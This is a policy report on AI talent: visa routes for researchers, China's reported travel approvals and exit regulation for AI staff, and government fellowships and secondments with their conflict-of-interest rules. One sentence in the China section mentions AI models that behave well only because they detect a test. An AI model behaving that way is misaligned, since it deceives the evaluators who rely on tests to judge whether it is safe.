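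**Admission draws talent from rivals.** The effect depends heavily on what the researchers would have done otherwise. If the 87 who stayed in America would have built frontier models in Beijing, their absence has probably slowed Chinese labs. If they would have taught at universities there, the effect is smaller. China now produces so many good researchers that losing a few dozen a year may hardly matter, except for the rare person who could found a company like Moonshot. Even a successful policy would make AI safer only if the leading country used its advantage to be careful.

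Moving a researcher from one country to another doesn't add to the world's supply of researchers, so it speeds up AI only if she gets more done in the new place. That is likely if she moves from a university with few chips to a frontier lab with hundreds of thousands, though the gain will be smaller if compute limits the lab more than staff do. An O-1A visa for someone already at DeepMind probably changes the pace of research very little. A student visa could change it more if it leads someone to become a researcher who would otherwise have become a banker in Mumbai.

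The security argument is the hardest to assess because the relevant evidence is secret. The list in The Washington Times can't settle it, because it covers people who ended up leading Chinese institutions and leaves out everyone who stayed in America. One person on the list, Wang Zhongyuan, had worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and no American visa policy would have kept him from learning there. Training foreign researchers spreads knowledge when they leave, but refusing to train them would also turn away some who would have stayed for good.

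In his memorandum, Biden named insider threats among the methods foreign states use to obtain American research, but also asked officials to consider a narrower visa check. The two are consistent if the check delays many harmless people and catches few spies, but the memorandum gives no figures. Heavy-handed screening can also do damage. Sheehan and Zhuang describe indictments of Chinese researchers that frightened many others and then often collapsed, and they cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of ethnically Chinese university researchers felt racially profiled by the government. Some of them may have left because of it and taken their knowledge with them.

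Trump's replacement memorandum contains a more promising idea, that the government could help AI companies vet their own staff. A visa officer screens a researcher once, often years before the researcher knows anything worth stealing. Vetting by the company could continue as a person gains access to more sensitive work, and it would cover Americans too.

### A visa for safety work

None of the visas described here selects for safety research. The O-1A criteria include prizes, influential publications and high pay, which favour people who already do well in mainstream AI. The waiver comes closer, because applicants have to explain why their work serves the national interest. An expert in testing models for dangerous abilities could make a strong case, but so could somebody who plans to train a larger model. Under the 2022 guidance, work in a critical technology counts as evidence of national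 interest, whether or not the work makes the technology safer.

USCIS could add safety testing to its examples without a new law. But "safety" is hard to define. Research on making models follow instructions, for instance, can both prevent accidents and make a product more valuable. Applicants would also soon learn which words to use to present their work as safety research. Once they had a green card, they could take any job, and deporting a permanent resident for changing her research topic would be wrong and impractical.

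Selecting researchers by employer would be easier. The J-1 exchange visa has no annual cap and lets researchers stay for up to five years, and the State Department already runs a scheme under which approved sponsors place foreign scientists in companies. It could set up a similar scheme for evaluation groups, university safety centres and public institutes. The visa should let researchers move between approved hosts, because otherwise a researcher who criticised her host could lose her right to stay. The H-1B cap exemption for research non-profits already favours some of the same employers.

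However, a visa can't create a job, and safety groups outside the labs may lack money more often than they lack visas. Grants are better suited to supporting safety research, because the funder chooses the project and pays for it. Britain could have reserved its fund's £54 million for safety research and still brought in 60 to 80 people. That would be a large addition if Olson is right that the world's full-time safety researchers might fit on one transatlantic flight, provided the recruits weren't already among them.

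## China's travel approvals for leading AI researchers

Some of China's leading AI researchers are no longer free to accept the visas and grants that other countries use to attract them. They reportedly need official permission before every trip abroad, even if they work for private companies. Since September 2026, a published regulation has also let ministries bar citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving China.

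The travel approvals and exit bans are separate measures, though press coverage often confuses them. Exit bans apply to people accused of breaking a rule, while the travel approvals apply to people who have done nothing wrong but whom the government considers too valuable to lose. The regulation on exit bans is public, but what outsiders know about the approvals comes almost entirely from journalists' unnamed sources.

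### From advice to permission

In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without forbidding it. The officials reportedly worried that travellers would give away secrets, or that the United States would have an executive arrested to gain leverage, as Beijing believed it had done with Meng Wanzhou of Huawei in 2018. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab, had just startled American investors with its cheap and capable models. A few weeks after the Journal's report, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some of its staff.

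The requirement became public on 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad. ThePrint published the full report as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their travel plans to the authorities, but did not necessarily have to wait for an answer. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

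Four months later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, stresses that the measure is not a blanket ban and may not cover the families of everyone on the list. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people about the family rule, and officials plan to add more names over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

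| Date | Measure | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice not to visit the United States | Report from unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Passports held at DeepSeek | Report from unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval before each trip for selected people at private firms | Report from unnamed sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Regulations on outbound investment | Published law |
| 15 September 2026 | Regulation on exit and entry | Published law |
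| September 2026 | Approval for some spouses and children | Report from unnamed sources |

*The dates of reported measures are those of the news reports. The measures may have begun earlier.*

The reports of approvals are probably right in outline, because they fit what China has long done with other scientists, but they depend heavily on Bloomberg. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's May story but said Reuters could not immediately verify it. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Some details also changed in the retelling. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says researchers at several private companies handed over their passports, whereas Bloomberg mentioned this practice only at state-owned enterprises. Nobody outside the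 government seems to know how many people are on the list, which office grants permission, or how often it refuses.

### Older controls on scientists and officials

For years, China has limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, who often have to leave their passports with their employers. 吳 (2026) reports in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that these limits sometimes applied to families too. In 2023, civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises told Reuters that the rules on private trips were tightening.

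Extending the controls to private companies is new. Most of China's top AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT, mainly at technology giants and start-ups, so controls designed for state employees would have missed it. The older controls are also easier to defend, because a nuclear weapons scientist knows on joining that the work is secret and that the state is the only customer. An engineer who joined Alibaba, which sells shares in New York, may not have known that a promising research result would end her freedom to holiday abroad.

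### What the exit regulation allows

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the exit and entry regulation on 29 June 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Much of it covers matters unrelated to technology, such as visa agents, safety warnings for tourists, and foreigners who lie on their applications.

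Article 4 of the official text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), sets out who can be stopped from leaving China.

- Immigration authorities can bar a citizen who has served a period of administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts from six months to three years after the penalty ends.
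- A central government department or a provincial government can bar someone who has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban lasts from six months to three years after the person returns to China.
- The commerce ministry and other central departments can bar someone who violates "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 gives no time limit for this ban.

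The technology clause is the loosest and gives AI researchers the most reason to worry. It requires no earlier penalty, whereas a ban for crossing the border illegally begins only after the person has been punished. The danger to security need only be possible, and the words "or other regulations" allow for future rules.

Even so, the clause is narrower than some reports suggested. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) opened by describing a bar on citizens "deemed a potential threat" to technology security. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that there must also be a violation, and that officials may not bar people solely because of their occupation or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from Japan's trade-control centre CISTEC, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever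 national security might be at risk, whether or not the person has broken a specific rule.

The wording favours the Chinese lawyers, but it may not matter much in practice. The country's main exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets central departments bar anyone who may endanger national security and interests from leaving the country, so an official could have used it to stop an AI researcher at the airport. The new regulation adds an explicit link between technology exports and the right to travel, which companies and their staff will notice.

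Companies are likely to be cautious because it is hard to know what counts as exporting technology. Song and Guan advise them to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, a portable device or even a conversation could transfer controlled knowledge. They recommend particular care when a core team relocates or an employee plans to join a foreign competitor. They also suggest that key technical staff check before travelling whether what they know is controlled, and record that they did. A cautious legal department could therefore stop a researcher from attending a conference without any instruction from the government.

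Anyone given a travel ban should normally get written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge it, but the authorities can withhold this notice if it might affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". This exception could easily cover a ban for endangering technological security, so some researchers may learn of their ban only at passport control. ChinaAid's *China’s new exit rules expand travel bans, raising transnational repression concerns* objects to this provision in particular. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, complained that the rules give legal cover to border practices that previously lacked it and leave officials more discretion.

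The Cyberspace Administration of China tried to reassure ordinary travellers a week before the regulation took effect, writing online that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel (Associated Press, in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). This is believable for tourists, since the regulation does not introduce a general requirement for permission to leave. It does not help researchers on the approval list, who have to ask permission even when they have a legitimate reason to travel.

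### The legal basis of the approvals

None of the published rules described here requires private-sector AI researchers to get permission before traveling. 吳 suggests that the September regulation gives the government a legal basis to extend its controls, but Article 4 covers violators and does not mention their relatives.

Song and Guan describe a similar arrangement for public officials. An employer may require approval for a trip or keep an official's passport, and an official who ignores these requirements commits an internal administrative offence. Border officers can stop her only if a competent authority has formally imposed a ban and notified them. If the same is true for private researchers, a researcher on the list who still had her passport might be able to board a plane without permission. She would still have to consider what could happen to her job, her company's licences and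 her family, and whether officials would accuse her of an export violation when she came back.

Officials could also use the regulation against people who disguise the purpose of a trip. Under Article 3, travellers must give true reasons when they apply to leave. Officials can demand documents and electronic data to check those reasons, and can refuse an application for a false statement alone, such as describing a job interview in California as a holiday.

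### Leaks, poaching and the Manus case

Bloomberg's sources said that a central aim of the approvals is to prevent technology leaks. Chinese officials have good reason to think that American companies want China's researchers. These companies can outbid almost any Chinese employer, and researchers who accept take their know-how with them. Travel also gives recruiters a chance to meet people who would not answer an email.

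Officials became more worried when a whole company was about to leave. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion. Many people in China saw the deal as a loss of technology and talent, and the government opened an investigation. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving the country. The Financial Times reported that the ban covered two co-founders. In April, Beijing ordered the purchase undone, and Meta has since begun to separate the two companies' operations and data.

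There is little evidence that the Manus case caused the travel approvals. Bloomberg's sources said that the approvals weren't necessarily linked to the case, and the advice against visiting the United States came a year before it. The case probably made officials more willing to extend existing controls. It also showed founders that moving a company's headquarters to Singapore doesn't put it beyond Beijing's reach while they still travel on Chinese passports and visit China.

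China tightened its rules on the movement of companies and money at about the same time. Li Qiang signed new regulations on outbound investment on 5 May 2026, which took effect on 1 July, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). The regulations do not restrict travel, but a founder who wants to take a company abroad has to move its ownership as well as its staff. Song and Guan treat the investment and exit rules as parts of a single policy on how Chinese people and firms may operate across borders.

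### Whether the approvals keep talent in China

China can almost certainly carry out the policy. The people concerned work for a small number of companies, and the state controls the border. Officials can also list people by name, which avoids the problem of defining "AI researcher" that complicates every licensing proposal.

The approval requirement will also keep some people in China who would otherwise have left. Its effect on everyone else is less clear. Because the criteria are secret, a young engineer can't tell whether she will need approval to travel in five years, so the policy may influence far more people than it covers.

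A 24-year-old about to finish her master's degree might have to choose between a job at DeepSeek and a doctorate in Toronto. In the past, she could have taken the job and moved abroad later. Now, she would still be free to travel if she did badly at DeepSeek, but if she did very well, she, her husband and their children might need permission to leave. She could lose the option of working abroad just when foreign employers would want her, so if she cares about that option, she should go to Toronto now. Bloomberg's report raises the same possibility, that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying and going.

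Lin may still prefer to stay in China, where her friends and parents live and leading companies pay well. The United States has also made entry harder. China's exit controls would harm China more if American visa policy were more welcoming.

The same reasoning applies to Chinese researchers already abroad. Someone who returns from Stanford to lead a team in Beijing may find it hard to leave again. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most of these researchers stay in America anyway, so the number deterred from returning could be small. But a few returnees have founded important companies, and those are the people officials would most want on the list.

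The best evidence on how much China needs returnees is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), a study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for Stanford's Hoover Institution. It traced the education and careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

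This suggests that China could lose many returnees and still build excellent models. DeepSeek may not be typical, though, because its founder has said he likes to hire recent graduates of Chinese universities. The study also counts authors equally, so it can't show whether those with foreign experience contributed more than the others. And because it describes careers from before the approvals became widespread, it helps show how much China could lose but doesn't show how researchers have reacted.

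China is meanwhile trying to recruit foreigners with research grants and the K visa. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way. Exit controls won't help China recruit. The bans in Article 4 apply only to Chinese citizens, but foreign governments have reported that China also refused to let some of their citizens leave, often because of security investigations. Foreign scientists who hear about this may not distinguish between the two kinds of case.

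Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). He is probably right over ten or twenty years, but travel restrictions may work better over two or three, because the people who matter most are already in China and the students the restrictions drive away would not have led a major project by then. A government that expects the AI race to be decided soon could accept losing those students.

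No public data can yet show whether the approvals lead researchers to leave China early. Researchers who leave early rarely explain why, and the approvals are too recent to show up in the career histories that Zegart and Johnston used. The first sign might be a rise in the share of top Chinese graduates who start doctorates abroad, although American visa restrictions could hide it.

### Lost contact between safety researchers

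Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series, and they also talk at scientific conferences. These meetings let them compare methods for testing dangerous models and learn whether the other side takes a risk seriously. They can also build enough trust that researchers would talk to each other after an accident.

There is little direct evidence that travel controls have prevented these meetings. The closest evidence is two cases the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another large Chinese start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The cancelled trip is the stronger case, though its purpose is unknown. Liang rarely appears in public and might have stayed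 at home anyway. No public report seems to identify a safety meeting that failed because China refused permission to an AI researcher, but such a refusal would usually stay private, with the organisers told only that the guest was busy.

Absences from conferences are even harder to interpret, since American visas are an obstacle too. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because many people had trouble entering the United States.

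Some contact can continue inside China. Foreign scientists travelled to Shanghai in July 2025 for a meeting of the International Dialogues. Travelling to China works well for famous professors who have the time, but it is less practical for an engineer at a frontier lab, whose employer may not want her to take a laptop there.

The Chinese participants in these dialogues have mostly been senior academics, and many prominent academics already faced travel limits. The new approvals affect people from companies, few of whom attended such meetings even before. Their absence could be the most serious loss, because although a professor can explain what Chinese scientists think about the risk that an AI system escapes human control, only someone from DeepSeek or Alibaba can say how the company tests its models before release and whether the results have ever delayed a launch.

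Researchers who do get permission may also speak less freely. The 2025 advice reportedly required people who visited the United States to tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Foreign colleagues who know this will be careful about what they say. Official approval could still help negotiations between governments, because a researcher who travels with it is more likely to be conveying a position that Beijing is prepared to support.

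The travel approvals should disrupt official talks least. Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 meeting to start a dialogue on superintelligence, according to a headline on Newtalk, which also published 黃's summary. If China wants an engineer in its delegation, it can approve the trip the same day. But diplomats usually depend on unofficial meetings to work out in advance which technical proposals are realistic, and these meetings are easier to disrupt.

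### Leakage and the safety of frontier models

Despite these losses, the controls may stop some dangerous knowledge from spreading. If a team discovered a cheap way to give a model expertise in biological weapons, everyone would be safer if its members did not move to several different companies and countries.

However, the approvals are badly designed for this purpose. Officials select people who matter to China's competition with America, and most of what those people know is valuable but not especially dangerous. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and a travel rule can't stop anyone from downloading them and removing the safeguards. Information can also leave China without anyone travelling. InternetUA reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI passed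 users' prompts to Claude, an American model made by Anthropic, and that Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July 2026.

A travel rule can hold back knowledge that researchers have never written down. A scholar named Li at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". Li was describing the combined effect of American and Chinese restrictions, and expected elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers found it harder. But China's approvals are aimed at the elite, so the combined restrictions could leave very few people with first-hand knowledge of both countries' labs.

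Tacit knowledge includes safety skills, such as recognising when a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test. The approvals limit the spread of these skills, but they mainly limit the spread of skills for building better models, because far more Chinese researchers work on capabilities than on safety.

Keeping researchers in China might slow frontier research slightly, because a researcher in Hangzhou usually has less compute than she would at an American lab. It would also make the race between China and the United States closer, which is bad for safety if the leader would have used a longer lead to be careful.

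The approvals also weaken researchers' power to object to reckless decisions, an effect on safety that gets less attention. Researchers at an American lab can object partly because they can leave. Suppose Lin took the job at DeepSeek and found that her team was about to release a model that had failed a serious safety test. She could complain to her manager, but she couldn't easily resign and join a lab in London, and if she went abroad to warn people, her family might not be able to come with her. She could still move to another Chinese company or go to a regulator, but her employer would know that her threat to leave was weaker.

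### The right to leave

Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this a treaty obligation. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so China is not fully bound by it. The covenant is still the best available standard for judging the policy.

A state may restrict this right by law if the restriction is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. In 1999, the UN committee that interprets the covenant added that restrictions must be proportionate. In an example close to this case, it said a state would not meet the conditions if it kept a person from leaving merely because that person holds state secrets.

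By this standard, the exit bans for technology violations are partly defensible. They rest on a published rule and require some wrongdoing. The lack of a time limit and the power to withhold notice are harder to justify, because a person can't effectively challenge a ban she doesn't know about. The approvals do worse. If no published law requires them, they fail the first condition, and they apply to people because of what they know. The rule for families is the hardest to defend. A researcher's ten-year-old son has no secrets, and the most obvious reason to control his travel is to make sure that his mother comes home. (Officials reportedly describe the aim as closing a route for leaks, but as 吳 notes, others suspect that they want to stop whole families from fleeing.)

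Democracies have also stopped scientists from travelling abroad. In 1952 the US State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport because of his politics, and he missed a meeting in London on the structure of proteins, his own subject. Six years later, in *Kent v. Dulles*, the Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects, and that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of applicants' beliefs.

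An open society also has practical reasons to avoid exit controls. The United States depends heavily on foreign-born AI researchers, many of whom came partly because they could leave again. If Washington began to require permission for trips to Shanghai or Paris, future students might choose Toronto or stay at home. A government that wants to keep its researchers can offer them permanent residence, compute, money and interesting work, which also attract new ones.

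These incentives won't prevent every leak, so an open society might still want some control over people who know something truly dangerous. American security clearances are a better model for that than the Chinese list. Clearance holders generally have to report private foreign travel and get approval for it, but they applied for the clearance and knew the conditions. They can also give it up by changing jobs, though they must still keep the secrets. A frontier lab could attach similar conditions to a few posts that involve its most dangerous research. Some good researchers would refuse those posts, and the lab would have to pay the others more.

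## Fellowships and secondments that bring AI specialists into government

Governments that don't want to stop researchers from leaving can still try to bring them in temporarily. Few people would give up a frontier lab's salary for a career in the civil service, but some would do so for a year or two, especially if they could return to their old jobs. Short postings can bring in expertise that a ministry could not afford to hire permanently, but they also place people who expect to return to industry in the agencies that may have to regulate it.

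### Ways to borrow a specialist

The simplest arrangement is a fixed-term appointment, in which an agency employs and pays the specialist for a set period. Presidential Innovation Fellows, senior technologists placed in American federal agencies, serve for a year and can extend to two, according to the program's *Common questions*. The US Digital Corps takes younger people for two years and aims to move them into permanent federal jobs.

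The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments and some non-profits lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. The home institution usually keeps paying the salary, and the agency reimburses an agreed share. This suits professors who want to keep their tenure. Companies don't qualify, so frontier labs can't lend staff under the act.

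Charities pay for privately funded fellowships. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. By 2025 it had more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to its *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Congressional offices have small budgets, so they find it hard to turn down an expert they don't have to pay.

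Last, a company can second its staff directly to government. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* notes that Congress has passed few laws permitting this. The Defense Department has one such scheme, and its rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, say the company can keep paying the person it lends.

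### The hiring drive after Biden's order

Biden's executive order of October 2023 eased visas for AI researchers and started a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. In April 2024, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported that agencies had hired about 170 people and planned to hire more than 500 others by September 2025. The Defense Department separately planned to hire thousands. By November 2024, the Office of Personnel Management counted over 250 "AI practitioners" who had started work in the first year (OPM (2024)).

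Many of the people hired through the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's recruitment drive were probably not AI researchers, because the "AI and AI-enabling" roles it sought to fill included lawyers, economists, product managers and recruiters as well as people who build models. Some joined permanently, and others took temporary posts that could last up to four years. They earned ordinary federal salaries of up to $191,900 in 2024, and the drive had no partner companies to lend staff. Even so, applications in early 2024 were twice as high as in the same months of the two previous years.

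Most of the recruits lost their jobs soon after Trump took office. Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 of them, told Bennett in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that she estimated roughly 10% were still in the federal government. That would be about 25 people, but it is one recruiter's estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration.

Quirarte's figure may be a little low. The Digital Corps graduated its largest class so far in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years and the government announced no new class in 2025, so most of these graduates must have joined in 2024, during the hiring drive. Either Quirarte wasn't counting them or more than 25 people survived.

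Recent recruits were easy to dismiss because federal employees have limited job protection during a probationary period, which generally lasts one or two years, according to *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed hundreds of recent technology recruits who were on probation or fixed terms. A hiring drive that brings in many people at once therefore creates a large group that the next president can remove within weeks. The cuts also threatened AI oversight directly. Lawfare reported a plan to dismiss 497 probationary staff at the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute.

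Trump also abolished the Presidential Management Fellows, a graduate scheme dating from 1978, and agencies dismissed hundreds of its fellows or put them on leave (Fortune (2025)). Deirdre Mulligan, who had run the White House's AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now hesitate to work for the government.

### The Tech Force

About 322,000 federal employees left the government between January and November 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). In December the personnel office announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The program pays between $150,000 and $200,000 a year, and applicants need neither a degree nor a minimum amount of experience (Smith (2025)). Most recruits are early in their careers. Companies also supply experienced managers, who take unpaid leave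 and become federal employees while they serve.

OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's public-sector business. Of the five companies with frontier labs that Epoch AI covers, only Anthropic was not a partner. The partners offer training, nominate employees for the management jobs, and agree to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards. In March 2026 officials expected more than 100 managers to join through these nominations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

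Hiring has been slow. By May 2026 the Tech Force had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 60 were working by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, said in January that he worried about finding enough candidates, not about demand from agencies, but weak demand seems to have been the bigger problem. In June Kupor told agencies in a memorandum, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026), that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, some of them from the Tech Force, were ready to be hired.

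Money may be part of the reason. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, agencies have to pay for Tech Force members from their own budgets. A Department of Energy official also complained that it takes a long time to get new people started. The first recruits' full terms end in spring 2028, so nobody yet knows how many will stay in government afterward.

The Tech Force is also a weak test of whether governments can borrow AI researchers, because it mostly recruits software engineers. LawAI found that the Tech Force's projects focus more on replacing old computer systems and using AI in agencies than on testing what frontier models can do. LawAI argues that adding such tests would help attract good people, because outsiders rarely get to do this kind of national-security work. The Pentagon has started a similar two-year scheme called War Force, also to help it use AI (Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon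 recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*).

Britain has tried the same idea on a much smaller scale. In July 2025 its technology department announced an Open-Source AI Fellowship, which places AI specialists in government for a year to build tools for public services. Meta paid for it with a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The grant would cover about six people at the bottom of the Tech Force pay scale. Unlike Tech Force managers, the fellows don't have to be on leave from the company that pays. But Meta publishes AI models that anyone can download, so it still benefits if the government gets used to building on them.

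### A lab employee on leave

Suppose Dana, the engineer who wanted three more weeks of testing, takes a year's unpaid leave from her company to work for a federal agency. The company has already awarded her $1.2 million in shares, which become hers ("vest") in equal quarterly instalments over three years. During her year in government she would receive $400,000 in shares, at least twice her federal salary. She expects to return to her old job afterwards.

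Two criminal laws apply to Dana. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone except the government to pay federal employees for their government work, and both Dana and her company could face prosecution for breaking it. Section 208 forbids her to work on matters in which she has a financial interest.

*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a March opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, addressed the first law and concluded that shares like Dana's can normally continue to vest. She earned them before she joined the government, and they would vest on the same dates if she had taken parental leave, so the company isn't paying her for public service. The conclusion could change if the company gave her new shares during her posting, or offered better benefits to people on government leave than to people on other kinds of leave. The Office also advised companies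 to make any discretionary awards before they choose whom to nominate, because a later award could look like a reward for joining the government.

Section 208 is the bigger problem for oversight. Normally an official can resolve a conflict by selling the shares. Dana could sell the shares she already owns, but not those that haven't vested. Selling wouldn't be enough anyway, because the law treats the company's financial interests as her own while she remains an employee, even an unpaid one (Office of Government Ethics). To remove the conflict she would have to resign, and employees who resign typically forfeit their unvested shares. The Tech Force doesn't ask its managers to resign or forfeit shares. Kupor (2026) wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that making recruits give up these shares would be unworkable, and he is probably right that few would come.

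That leaves recusal, where Dana tells her agency about the conflict and colleagues handle any matter that affects her company. Recusal is easy enough if she is rebuilding a tax database. If her agency tests frontier models, she can't help test her own lab's model, although she may understand it better than anyone else at the agency. She might also have to avoid some decisions about other labs. An order that delayed a rival's launch by three months could bring her company customers, and lawyers would find it difficult to decide whether this effect is direct and predictable enough to require recusal.

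Even perfect recusal leaves several gaps.

- Section 208 covers particular matters, such as a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at a few companies. It doesn't cover broad policies that affect a large and varied group, so Dana could help to write a national AI strategy that raises the value of her shares.
- Had Dana resigned and merely hoped to return, the law would not treat the lab's interests as hers until she began negotiating for a job. A separate ethics rule generally keeps officials out of cases involving a former employer, but only for a year.
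- Both laws apply to the executive branch. Fellows in congressional offices follow the ethics rules of the House or Senate instead.
- Dana may learn how her company's rivals train and test their models. It would be illegal to pass on their secrets, but she can't forget them when she returns to work, and a breach would be very hard to prove.

Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that he would not have let someone with AI shares advise the government on AI. Kupor is less worried about such holdings, and joked that "the ethics lawyers hate me" for saying so. He argues that government benefits from people who have managed engineers in industry.

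Kupor's argument is reasonable for ordinary technology projects but would not apply well to oversight of frontier labs. The Office of Legal Counsel relied partly on the personnel office's assurance that recruits would work on discrete technology projects and not make policy. It also assumed a large listed company with many kinds of customers, which sounds more like Microsoft than a lab whose whole business is AI. It declined to give guidance on start-ups. If an agency had Dana decide whether frontier models are safe to release, it would lose much of the legal reassurance that let her keep her shares.

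### Fellows and their funders

Horizon's fellows don't usually have a lab job to return to, but critics worry about who funds them. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*.

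Open Philanthropy has long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics mainly feared that fellows would steer lawmakers towards that danger and away from present harms such as discrimination, and towards licensing rules that leading labs could easily afford. Horizon replies that it is non-partisan and takes no policy positions, and that the offices where fellows work decide what the fellows do.

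Horizon's reply answers the charge that funders give fellows orders, but a funder can also influence the advice Congress gets by paying for a scheme that attracts people who already share its concerns, even if they all advise honestly. But the complaint doesn't show that any fellow changed a bill to please a donor, and congressional offices without a fellow still get advice on AI, much of it from company lobbyists. The obvious remedy would be for Congress to pay for its own experts. Until it does, offices should disclose who pays their fellows, and fellowships should raise money from donors who disagree with each other.

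The Tech Force managers are more closely tied to their backers than Horizon's fellows are. A foundation that has paid a fellow's salary for a year has little influence over the fellow once the posting ends, but Dana's company will decide whether to promote her when she returns.

### What fellows do next

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page of advice for donors, states that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because the programme was young and few people had finished it. "Policy" can also include think tanks, whose staff have no public authority. And people who apply to Horizon already want to work on policy, so many of them might have done so without it.

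A fellowship can lead to a lasting job. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress in 2017 and stayed on as an adviser. But in the ten years before Trump abolished the Presidential Management Fellows program, about half of its finalists never got a federal job, according to LawAI, partly because agencies had to pay an $8,000 fee for each one they hired.

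There is even less evidence that fellows change decisions. Biden's task force credited its recruits with writing policy on the government's own use of AI, and Bennett reported that they worked on cutting Social Security waiting times and simplifying tax returns. This work is useful, but it is little evidence of an effect on oversight of the labs, and somebody else might have done it anyway. A better test would compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with similar offices that asked and didn't. Fellowships could run this study cheaply if more offices apply than they can serve, but none seems to have done so.

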